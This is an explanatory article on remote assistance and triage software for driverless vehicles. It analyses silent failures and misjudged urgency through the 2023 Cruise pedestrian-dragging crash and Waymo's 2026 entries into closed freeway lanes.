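# Silent failures and misjudged urgency that robot triage software fails to flag

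## How robots ask for help and how software ranks the requests

In remote assistance, people at a distance help robots that cannot finish a task alone. Companies that run driverless taxis, automated trucks or delivery robots do this from operations centres, where a few staff cover a much larger fleet. A robot sends a help request for information, a decision or a takeover, and the person who answers, called a remote assistant, usually gives the robot guidance without steering it. Several robots may send requests at once, so triage software ranks the requests and alarms to determine which one a person sees first.

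This arrangement fails in two main ways. The software can rank a dangerous situation as routine, or it can receive no request because the robot does not detect that anything is wrong. Following one request from beginning to end helps show where each failure happens.

### From trouble to rescue

Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, splits the rescue into five steps:

1. The robot detects a situation it cannot handle and reduces the risk.
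2. It calls for help over a reliable connection.
3. A triage process finds a skilled person who is free.
4. That person comes to understand the scene.
5. That person has authority to act, or passes the case to someone who has.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, gives the steps in his talk only as headings, so most of the detail has to come from other sources. Much of it is in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study by the US research organisation MITRE. The study draws on data from two operations centres and on staff who had worked in others.

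A robot can't ask for help unless it detects the problem. Koopman calls the hard situations edge cases, meaning anything that training has covered too thinly, even if it looks ordinary to a person. Examples include an elephant on a city street, people dressed in yellow, and a pedestrian who is standing still but travelling at 20 miles per hour, presumably on a scooter. He thinks there are far too many edge cases to train for.

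How would a car notice? Liu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022), in *Intervention in Operation of a Vehicle Having Autonomous Driving Capabilities*, a patent of the driverless-car company Motional, give a long list of triggers. Some are plain faults, such as a failed brake or a camera that stops sending images. Others are thresholds: the car's confidence in a measurement drops below a set level, or its planning software finds too few usable paths to the destination. The car can also compare its own motion with a model. From the throttle and steering commands at one moment, the model predicts the speed and direction at the next, and the monitoring program reports a failure when

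|measured − predicted| ≥ θ × |predicted|.

The patent offers values for the threshold θ from 1 percent to 50 percent. At 1 percent, a patch of wet leaves might set off a false alarm, in which the system treats a harmless situation as dangerous. At 50 percent, much can go wrong before anyone is alerted, and the likelier error is a missed alarm, in which a detector or ranking rule treats a dangerous situation as safe or routine. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms.

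After detecting trouble, the car has to make itself safer while it waits. The scheme of Liu and colleagues lists the components each fallback manoeuvre needs and scores how far the manoeuvre departs from normal driving. The software rules out any manoeuvre the damaged car cannot perform and picks the one closest to normal driving from the rest. If the planning software has failed, for instance, the car cannot work out a new route to a parking place, so it brakes along the path it already has. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip seeks a stopped state called the minimal risk condition. According to Rudin and colleagues, developers have indicated that their vehicles ask for help, and act on it, only at a complete stop. The MITRE team points out that this is unsuitable for a truck at highway speed, because the sudden stop is itself a hazard, and suggests that such a truck slow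 down in stages while it waits for an answer.

A car that calls for help may propose a route around a double-parked van for a person to approve, or it may ask the person to draw the route. Rudin and colleagues also describe exchanges that the person starts, by ordering a car to stop or changing its destination. A separate team tends to handle these, since there is no request to put in the queue. Rudin and colleagues recommend connecting the car through more than one mobile network, or a satellite link, and sending a small stream of basic data when bandwidth is poor.

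To route requests to people, a company can assign each remote assistant a fixed set of vehicles and expect the assistant to watch all of them. It can also run a single queue, from which the next free assistant takes the next request, or combine the two methods. A queue makes better use of staff, but the assistant knows nothing about the car until its request arrives.

That makes the fourth step slower, and nobody seems to have good public figures for how slow. Rudin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which drivers of partly automated cars took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over when the car told them to, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. A remote assistant has not been riding in the car and sees the street only through its sensors, so the MITRE team offers these numbers only as a baseline for future studies of remote assistants.

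Remote assistants often have less authority over a robot than an outsider would guess. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, who was inquiring into remote assistance, that its trucks act on a person's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. This protects against some bad advice, but a truck that misperceives the road could also reject good advice.

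### What the ranking rule looks at

Patents are the best public source on triage software, but they describe what a company might build and reveal little about what it runs. The simplest rule in Liu and colleagues is first come, first served. The alternative is to rank by urgency. In their examples, a vehicle on fire goes to the top, and a flat tyre on a car already parked somewhere safe goes near the bottom. The software might produce this ranking with a decision tree, by solving an optimisation problem, or by machine learning from a database of past requests.

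Nuro's *Methods and Apparatus for Prioritizing Supervisory Requests for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application that the self-driving company filed in April 2024, describes a fuller procedure. A vehicle sends a request for someone to monitor it, and the software decides whether the request needs a priority. If it does not, the request goes straight to the monitoring staff. Otherwise the software assigns a priority, places the request in the queue accordingly, and serves higher priorities first. The person who takes the request then decides whether the vehicle needs remote operation. If it does, the vehicle joins a second queue for an operator, so it may have to wait twice.

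The main claim does not say how to calculate the priority, which is the part that matters most here. The US patent examiner rejected the application in October 2025 for other reasons, including that a person could carry out the main claim with pencil and paper. Nuro could still contest the decision. The examiner also cited earlier documents that give more detail about the factors used to set priority. An application by Goldman and colleagues ranks requests by the vehicle's speed, the number of people in it, the length of the ride and the volume of traffic. Another gives a vehicle higher priority if it is travelling faster than the traffic around it. The examiner's own example of a reason for high priority was pedestrians near the vehicle.

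Software can also raise a request's rank the longer it waits, a rule called priority aging. *Remote operation queueing for autonomous vehicles* (Mertens, 2024), a patent of the robotaxi company Zoox, covers matching ranked requests to available staff. The patent examiner quotes a passage describing a form of priority aging, in which a request that nobody accepts in time returns to the queue with a higher score.

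Most of these inputs come from the vehicle, a point the patents do not dwell on. The vehicle's own sensors and software report the reason for the request, the confidence level, the number of passengers and the pedestrians nearby. The clock and outside traffic data are independent of the vehicle. But if a car has mistaken a person for a traffic cone, it will pass the mistake on to the triage software, which will then give the request a priority that would be reasonable for a traffic cone.

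### Where a danger drops out

A silent failure is one that produces no help request or alarm because the robot does not recognise it. It happens at the first of Koopman's five steps, so the other four never begin. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* calls this the first serious safety concern with remote assistance, because the computer driver has to be smart enough to know when to call. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* adds that meeting something the car cannot handle is not necessarily a safety issue, but becomes one when the car does not know that it is outside its competence.

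A silent failure differs from a lost connection, although both leave the operations centre without a request. When the connection is lost, the robot may well have detected the fault, and the centre can at least see that the link is down. In a silent failure, the link works and data keep arriving, so the robot looks healthy on the dashboard.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman distinguishes supervision, in which a person must notice the problem, from a role in which the automation must notice it and ask for help. A company that relies on a queue of requests has chosen the second arrangement for most of its fleet most of the time. This saves a great deal of labour, but the robot having trouble has to detect the problem itself.

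Misjudged urgency happens at the third step. The robot's request or alarm reaches the software, which ranks it as less urgent than it is. The cause may be a poor rule, or a sound rule applied to a wrong description. Both silent failures and misjudged urgency are missed alarms, but the robot's detector misses the danger in a silent failure, while the ranking rule misses it in misjudged urgency. Misjudged urgency, unlike a silent failure, leaves a record that somebody can reread.

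A correct ranking can become wrong while a robot waits for help. The flat tyre ranked low because the car had parked somewhere safe. If the street then floods, the car is in danger, but its request is unchanged and still ranked low. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens if a robot cannot stay acceptably safe while it waits, and the flooded street is a clear example. The problem arises between the third and fourth steps, and the remedy is to look at the scene again, or at least to stop treating the first ranking as final.

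### Ten dangers, six requests

In an invented example, a fleet of robots gets into ten dangerous situations in one day. In six of them the robot sends a help request, and in the other four it carries on without sending one. The triage software marks five of the six requests as urgent and leaves the sixth among the routine ones. Staff deal promptly with everything marked urgent.

That evening an analyst rereads the requests, sees that all six were dangerous, and reports that the software caught five out of six, a success rate of 83 percent. This is correct. But only five of the ten dangers got prompt attention, so the rate that matters to people near the robots is 50 percent. The two figures fit together by multiplication:

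share of dangers attended promptly = share that produced a request × share of those marked urgent

5/10 = 6/10 × 5/6

The analyst has measured only how well the software ranks the requests it receives. If the ranking were flawless, the analyst's figure would rise to 100 percent but the true figure would rise only to 60 percent, because four of the ten dangers never reached the software.

The success rate can even rise when the robots get worse at reporting danger. Suppose the software correctly marks five of six requests urgent, and then an update makes the robots slightly less sensitive, so they stop sending the awkward request it misjudged. The software now marks all five remaining requests urgent, and its measured success rate rises from 83 to 100 percent. Five dangers still get prompt attention, but the sixth has gone from a case of misjudged urgency to a silent failure, which is harder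 to find. A manager who watched only the success rate would probably think the system had improved.

A company cannot fix this by studying its request log more carefully or training a better ranking model on it, because the log records only requests and the four silent failures produced none. A day with four silent failures and a day with none can produce identical logs. To estimate the share of failures missing from the log, the company needs evidence that does not start with a request, such as collision reports, calls from the police, complaints from the public, or checks by a person on robots that have not asked for help. Rudin and colleagues suggest that assistants or supervisors could check in on each vehicle from time to time, as pilots do with an autopilot, but they do not report that any company does this.

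### Why the evidence is mostly about cars

In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. That order is a large part of why driverless cars dominate the public evidence. It does not cover a dangerous request that sat in a queue for half an hour but ended harmlessly. Rudin and colleagues say that published information about the operations centres themselves is limited. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the gap in information about remote assistance "unacceptable". Its report on an investigation that began in February 2026, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, describes the industry's reliance on remote workers as largely unknown to the public until then.

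The crash-reporting order does not cover humanoid robots in homes, and what outsiders know about remote support for them comes largely from the makers. When 1X opened orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said that owners could schedule a staff member to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Booking sessions in advance leaves open how the company would learn that a robot was in trouble between them. Koopman expects robots of every kind to meet the difficulties that robotaxis have met, including detecting edge cases with serious consequences and staying safe until help arrives. He is extrapolating from cars, but this seems fair for silent failures at least, since a home robot that relies on help requests also has to notice a problem before it can report one.

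## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a car that misread its own collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian. Its software detected the collision and opened a link to remote staff within seconds. But it placed the woman at the side of the car, when she was in front of it and then, a moment later, under it. The car then pulled over, as its designers intended after a less severe collision, dragging her about 20 feet.

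The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about four fifths of the shares. Most of what is public about the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and then released in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from both reports and recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on the car.

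### Before the impact

The car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt named Panini, had nobody in it. It stopped at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The Bolt's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, had detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the collision, and the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. When the light turned green, both cars set off. She stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the collision.

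The pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. In that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman thinks the car may still have broken California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Oncoming traffic then held her up in the Nissan's lane. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, so a likely crash in the next lane did not trigger braking.

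The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She was on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds as it swerved left and then right. It then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed face down about 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph and had 0.78 seconds to stop. It sped up slightly, started braking with a quarter of a second left, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

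Exponent calculates that the Cruise car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded braking the moment she landed. Koopman concludes that a stop was physically possible. That is true, but the calculation allows no time to recognise her. Koopman's stronger argument is that the car had an earlier warning. It was tracking the pedestrian when the Nissan hit her a few feet away, yet it continued at much the same speed. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

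Exponent does not make the same allowance for what the car did after the collision. It says an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

### Why the car moved again

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper touches the woman, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
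| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a fault state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its next move depended largely on what it had hit and where. The collision software put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group and everything else in a second group, which it treated as vulnerable road users, meaning people outside a vehicle. The software had lost the label "pedestrian" in the last two seconds before the impact, but according to Exponent this did not change the response, since the software treated an unidentified small object the same way as a person.

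The software misjudged where the pedestrian was. It took the point of impact from her tracked position just before contact, when the car's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of her and only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still visible. The software therefore recorded a side impact. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it treated a side impact as less severe and ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road. The reasoning behind this rule is redacted, but presumably a person hit from the side is less likely to be in the way when the car drives forward.

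Even under that rule, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. If either its position estimate or its map had been right, the car might well have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman calls this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts work as built but the design cannot cope with the situation. A monitor that checks only for broken parts would miss it.

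The car's sensors picked up evidence that she was underneath. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel went over her, and traction control activated while the car was dragging her. The car had also recorded, a few seconds earlier, another car hitting a pedestrian who then disappeared from tracking. Koopman compares this to forgetting that she was there.

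None of it changed the classification. The software had decided the type of collision using the track from just before the impact, and the parts of Exponent's analysis that Cruise left unredacted describe no step at which later evidence could change that decision. The wheel signals went to the software that monitors the vehicle's own condition. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, that software mistook a wheel spinning against the woman's leg for a failed wheel-speed sensor.

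This second mistake ended the dragging. The supposed fault put the car into a "degraded state" in which it had to stop. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman notes that Cruise's own definition of this state has the car slowing gradually, which fits the three seconds it took. Without the fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. The early stop was also lucky, because the car had still not recognised that anyone was there.

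### What the remote assistants saw

Cruise's remote assistants worked in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona. Mathews (2024) reports in *Fortune* that the car had already recorded a side collision and begun to pull over by the time a three-second video appeared on their screens.

About a week later, a Cruise employee interviewed members of the team. According to the employee's notes, one assistant saw "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

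Koopman concludes from this that the remote team seems to have known about the dragging almost at once. The notes don't quite show that, because someone could see a person hit, hear bumps and watch the car pull over without realising that she was underneath. The first recollection is also hard to reconcile with Exponent's reconstruction, in which she was on the Nissan's hood and then face down on the road before the Cruise car reached her. Quinn Emanuel could not check either account, because it learned of the two assistants only after Cruise's mass layoffs. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. An agent who was on duty that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked about the crash.

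An assistant probably couldn't have done much, because the car moved before anyone could use the link it had opened. If the link opened five seconds after the impact, the car came to rest 3.8 seconds later and was already stopping for most of that time. Going by the takeover times that Rudin and colleagues cite, even a driver sitting in the car would typically have needed most of those seconds to take control, and the assistants had no warning. An exceptionally quick assistant might have saved her a few feet.

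### From "Sev-1" to "Sev-0"

A bystander's call reached emergency dispatchers at 9:31 pm, two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted them. Rescuers arrived within minutes and used the car's link to ask the remote assistants to keep it still. At 9:40 the fire department was using heavy rescue tools to free the woman.

At 9:49, Cruise's incident team labelled the most serious crash in the company's history "Sev-1", its category for minor collisions. The team did not raise the label until 11:31, an hour and 42 minutes later, when it chose "Sev-0", defined in Luu's notes as a major incident with moderate to major injury or a death. The dragging was a silent failure, but the label was a case of misjudged urgency, because the team had received the alarm and ranked it too low.

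Koopman calls the first label unexplained and traces it to a passage where Quinn Emanuel says the remote assistance team had described the accident as a "minor collision". But that passage summarises an employee's notes from the next morning. As Luu reproduces them, the notes give the reason for the car's movement as "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover." This reads more like the car's classification than a person's judgement. If the incident team relied on it, the first human assessment repeated the car's error about where it had hit her. Nobody has established that this happened, though it would be consistent with what is known about triage that depends on the vehicle's description.

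The label probably did not delay the rescue, which the bystander and the fire department had already started, but it affected how many Cruise employees were looking at the crash. About 20 employees joined the online "war room" under Sev-1, and the company paged up to 200 more under Sev-0. Vogt joined at 11:55 pm, almost two and a half hours after the crash.

By then, an incomplete account had spread. At 9:32 the car had sent a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the Cruise car's path, but did not include the pullover. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. The video staff had received proved these reports wrong, and the war room soon focused almost entirely on correcting them. In its talking points, it told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

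Meanwhile, Cruise had better evidence that was not getting to the people who needed it. A contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told the contractor to bring in the phone with the photographs and not to post them in the usual channel, so the photographs did not reach the incident database until 2:23 am. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system notified nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6:28 am.

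The remote assistance centre had held data showing the car's movement since the first seconds. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, an engineer, looked at the data, concluded that the car had driven on one or two car lengths, and told the 77 people in the war room's chat channel. Quinn Emanuel found no other Cruise employee who had opened the data by then, and no sign that anyone had spoken to the assistants who dealt with the car before the internal review.

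Missing information can explain Cruise's conduct only on the first night. At 6:45 am the next day, senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the public statement. Communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon. In meetings with the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise relied on the full video to reveal the dragging, but the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed any of the regulators, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

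Safety and engineering staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The fleet kept running with the same collision software. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless fleet two days later.

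Smith objects to summarizing these events as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" because that leaves out the hit-and-run driver and the company's failure to tell the public the truth. The objection is fair when assigning blame, but for anyone designing remote assistance, the dragging is the part to study, because the car could have avoided it by staying stopped.

### Should the car have waited for a person?

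Koopman's main recommendation is that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after it detects a collision. This rule is attractive because it requires little of the software. Cruise's car misjudged the point of impact, had a faulty map and did not identify the legs in its camera images. But it correctly detected that it had hit something, and its own rules treated that object as a possible person, which is all the information a mandatory hold would have needed.

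The recommendation also exposes a weakness in the minimal risk condition, the stopped state the car was trying to reach. According to Koopman, SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. Leaving the lane makes sense after a breakdown, when the main danger is usually other traffic, but after a collision the car itself may be the danger. Koopman argues that the car should then not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath.

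Cruise's own staff may have seen the problem quickly. At a meeting with NHTSA the morning after the crash, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Those present disagree about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said it first.

A car stopped in a traffic lane is also dangerous, because other drivers can run into it and it can block an ambulance. San Francisco had complained repeatedly about disabled Cruise cars obstructing traffic, and Koopman suggests that these complaints may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road so fast. He accepts that leaving the lane quickly is generally desirable.

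The strength of this reply depends on the road and the length of the wait. The danger of standing still builds up with each minute and is greater in fast traffic, while the danger to someone under the car begins with the first few inches of movement. On a street with a 25 mph limit, with remote assistants connecting in about five seconds, a short wait looks clearly better. The argument is weaker on a motorway, or if an answer takes half an hour. Moving also has traffic risks, and NHTSA noted in its recall notice that extra movement after a crash can injure someone further or cause another crash. Neither Koopman nor Cruise puts numbers on the two dangers, so this case doesn't show exactly when moving becomes safer than waiting.

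The effectiveness of a hold also depends on the person who ends it. An assistant with a clear view from the side camera would probably have kept the car still, but one who had only a low-resolution clip and a message about a minor side collision might have approved the pullover. The assistant would need to check around and under the car before releasing it, and the car could not treat a lack of response from a busy operations centre as permission to move.

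Gentle contacts are another difficulty, because a rule for what to do after an impact cannot help if the car does not register one. On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, the software could lose track of a person lying beside the vehicle. Zoox says the problem does not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote team, but it does not report whether that system registered the scooter. Zoox updated the software on 270 vehicles.

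### The recall and the end of Cruise

Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian lying on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the software and says that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The company does not explain how the update works or mention a requirement to wait for a person. As far as the filing shows, the recall corrected the car's response to this kind of collision but left the software in control of that response.

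An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 40 percent if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it was one in 100 million. A single crash is too little evidence to establish the rate, but it suggests that the estimate of one in 100 million was optimistic.

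Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to do the same for the driverless fleet before resuming service, but driverless service never resumed. Vogt had resigned, and the company had laid off almost a quarter of its staff. According to Mathews, Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of Cruise's driving software was on public roads.

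GM has since turned to self-driving features for private cars. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, expects that work to lead back towards robotaxis, according to *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026). In October, *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* (Compton, 2026) described plans to bring the technology to more of the company's vehicles.

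## Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026

Cruise's car detected a collision but misjudged it. A car can also drive into danger without detecting anything unusual. In 2026, Waymo robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes and construction zones at least 24 times. Waymo says this sometimes happened because its software did not recognise the closure.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Response |
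|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | None listed before 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has new measures in place |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, recalls 3,871 vehicles and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updates its software on 6 November |
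| 9 November | 3 | California bars Waymo from its freeways on 11 November; Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide and recalls 4,488 vehicles |

The spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo wrote the report, as federal rules require of a company that recalls a product, and the agency published it. In Phoenix the cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area they drove between the cones that marked off a neighbouring lane. Waymo describes the defect as driving "at speed" into construction zones and attributes it to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

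The recall was a software update, which Waymo finished installing on 29 June. By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove past cones into closed lanes.

Those are probably the three cars that entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, says they entered the previous week, which fits 9 November, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the date as 5 November. The cars may have entered on separate occasions, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports.

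The day after the Burlingame entries, another Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to overtake the patrol car. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

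The California Department of Motor Vehicles issued an order against Waymo's driverless freeway operations on 11 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

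### Whether the cars asked for help

Waymo does not say in the spring recall report whether any of the 13 cars sent a help request before or after entering a closure, or who noticed first. Neither detail appears in the published accounts of the 11 autumn entries.

Witnesses have described some of what happened on 18 May. A Bay Area couple described speeding through a construction zone with police following, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the Waymo "started freaking out" as it approached a point where the lanes merged. So passengers and police noticed the danger during at least one trip, but it is unknown whether Waymo's staff had noticed it before them. Slade's description suggests that the car was having visible difficulty,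 which might have led it to call for help, but his description is not evidence that it did.

The traffic break is the only incident in which outsiders fairly clearly noticed at once, because the car was trying to get past the police. It is again unknown whether the car had contacted anyone at Waymo.

These cases therefore can't all be counted as silent failures. A car may have continued without sending a request, sent one that waited too long, or received bad advice, and each problem would need a different fix. The closest thing to a clue is in the amended report that Waymo sent NHTSA on 2 July, which lists changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. Waymo evidently thought its remote staff should be able to do more at that point, but we can't tell from the phrase what they did in May.

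### Why a closed lane may produce no request

A driverless car estimates which lanes it can use, and its planning software chooses a path through them. The triggers in Liu and colleagues' patent include low confidence in a measurement, too few usable paths, and movement that differs from the car's prediction. A car that misclassifies a closed lane as open can pass all three checks, because its confidence in the error may be high, the closed lane counts as an extra usable path, and the car moves down it as predicted. The software may even rate the closed lane above the others because it has no traffic.

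That would be a silent failure. Triage software has nothing to rank, and adding staff or shortening the queue would not help.

Waymo's wording also allows for a second kind of error, in which a car recognised the construction zone but gave priority to another hazard. Such a car would have had the information needed for a help request, but its driving software weighed the two dangers wrongly. This resembles misjudged urgency, except that it happens inside the car, before any triage software is involved. Better recognition would not fix this error, because the car would already have recognised the closure. Waymo wrote "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven Bay Area cars made each error.

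Another Waymo recall that spring concerned cars that could recognise a danger but fail to respond safely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

A request for help sent as the car enters a closed lane would also come late on a freeway. At 55 mph, a car covers about 400 feet in five seconds, roughly the time Cruise's assistants needed to connect in 2023. Unless the car slows down on its own, it could reach the workers before anyone has looked at its camera images.

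### The same mistake in several cars

Cars running the same software share many weaknesses, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Human drivers, by contrast, make mistakes for individual reasons, such as being tired or looking at a phone.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that cars wrongly enter a closure once in every 100 times they pass one, and that ten cars pass each closure. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of seven or more cars entering the same closure would be about one in a trillion. Now suppose the cone layout causes the mistake, so that all ten cars enter one closure in every 100 and none enter the other 99. The average is still one wrong entry per 100 passes, but all ten errors happen at the same site, where the workers may have just seen the first car come through.

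Waymo's figures look more like the second case, since 15 of the 24 entries came from just three days. This isn't proof, because Waymo's spring report does not give the number of closures involved, and those days may have had unusually many roadworks. But the entries on each spring date were similar enough for Waymo to describe them together.

Because the cars share a fault, one car's mistake shows that the others could make it too. If somebody notices the first mistake, Waymo can keep the whole fleet away from that road. This might have mattered in April, when one car entered a construction zone on 11 April and five more entries followed on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began meeting on the subject the next day. Waymo does not say when it learned of the first entry, so it may have missed the event, or known about it and judged it minor. It also gives no times for the seven entries on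 18 May, so it is unclear whether it had a chance to stop the later ones.

### Why the corrections did not end the problem

Waymo's first correction, in April, was mostly operational. The company improved what it calls awareness of freeway closures and the response to them. The Phoenix closures were planned and had signs at the ramps, so better advance information could plausibly have prevented those entries. On 18 May the cars instead entered through gaps between cones beside their lane, which a measure designed around closed ramps might not have covered.

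The June correction was much broader. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The word "might" suggests a low threshold, which should mean fewer missed closures, but the car still won't slow down if it detects no sign of a zone. Waymo also changed how it handles zones planned in advance. This may depend less on what the car's sensors detect, but it would not by itself cover an emergency closure.

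Nobody outside Waymo can say with confidence why the cars then failed in October and November. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and links that wording to the November recall report. It sounds like the June defect, at least in part, and the DMV treats the new incidents as a recurrence. The cars entered closed lanes 11 times in under six weeks, including three times just after an update meant to reduce such entries, so it is hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes, reported by Potter, as "largely isolated incidents". The November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the system, so the problem is not confined to one version.

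The traffic break may have exposed a gap in the June correction. Waymo told NHTSA that the new software responded better to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of freeway with no cones or signs. If the improvement worked only as Waymo described, it would not have applied to the car on Interstate 280.

There is also a problem with testing. If the true error rate is one closure in 100, a fleet still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 different closures without a mistake:

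0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

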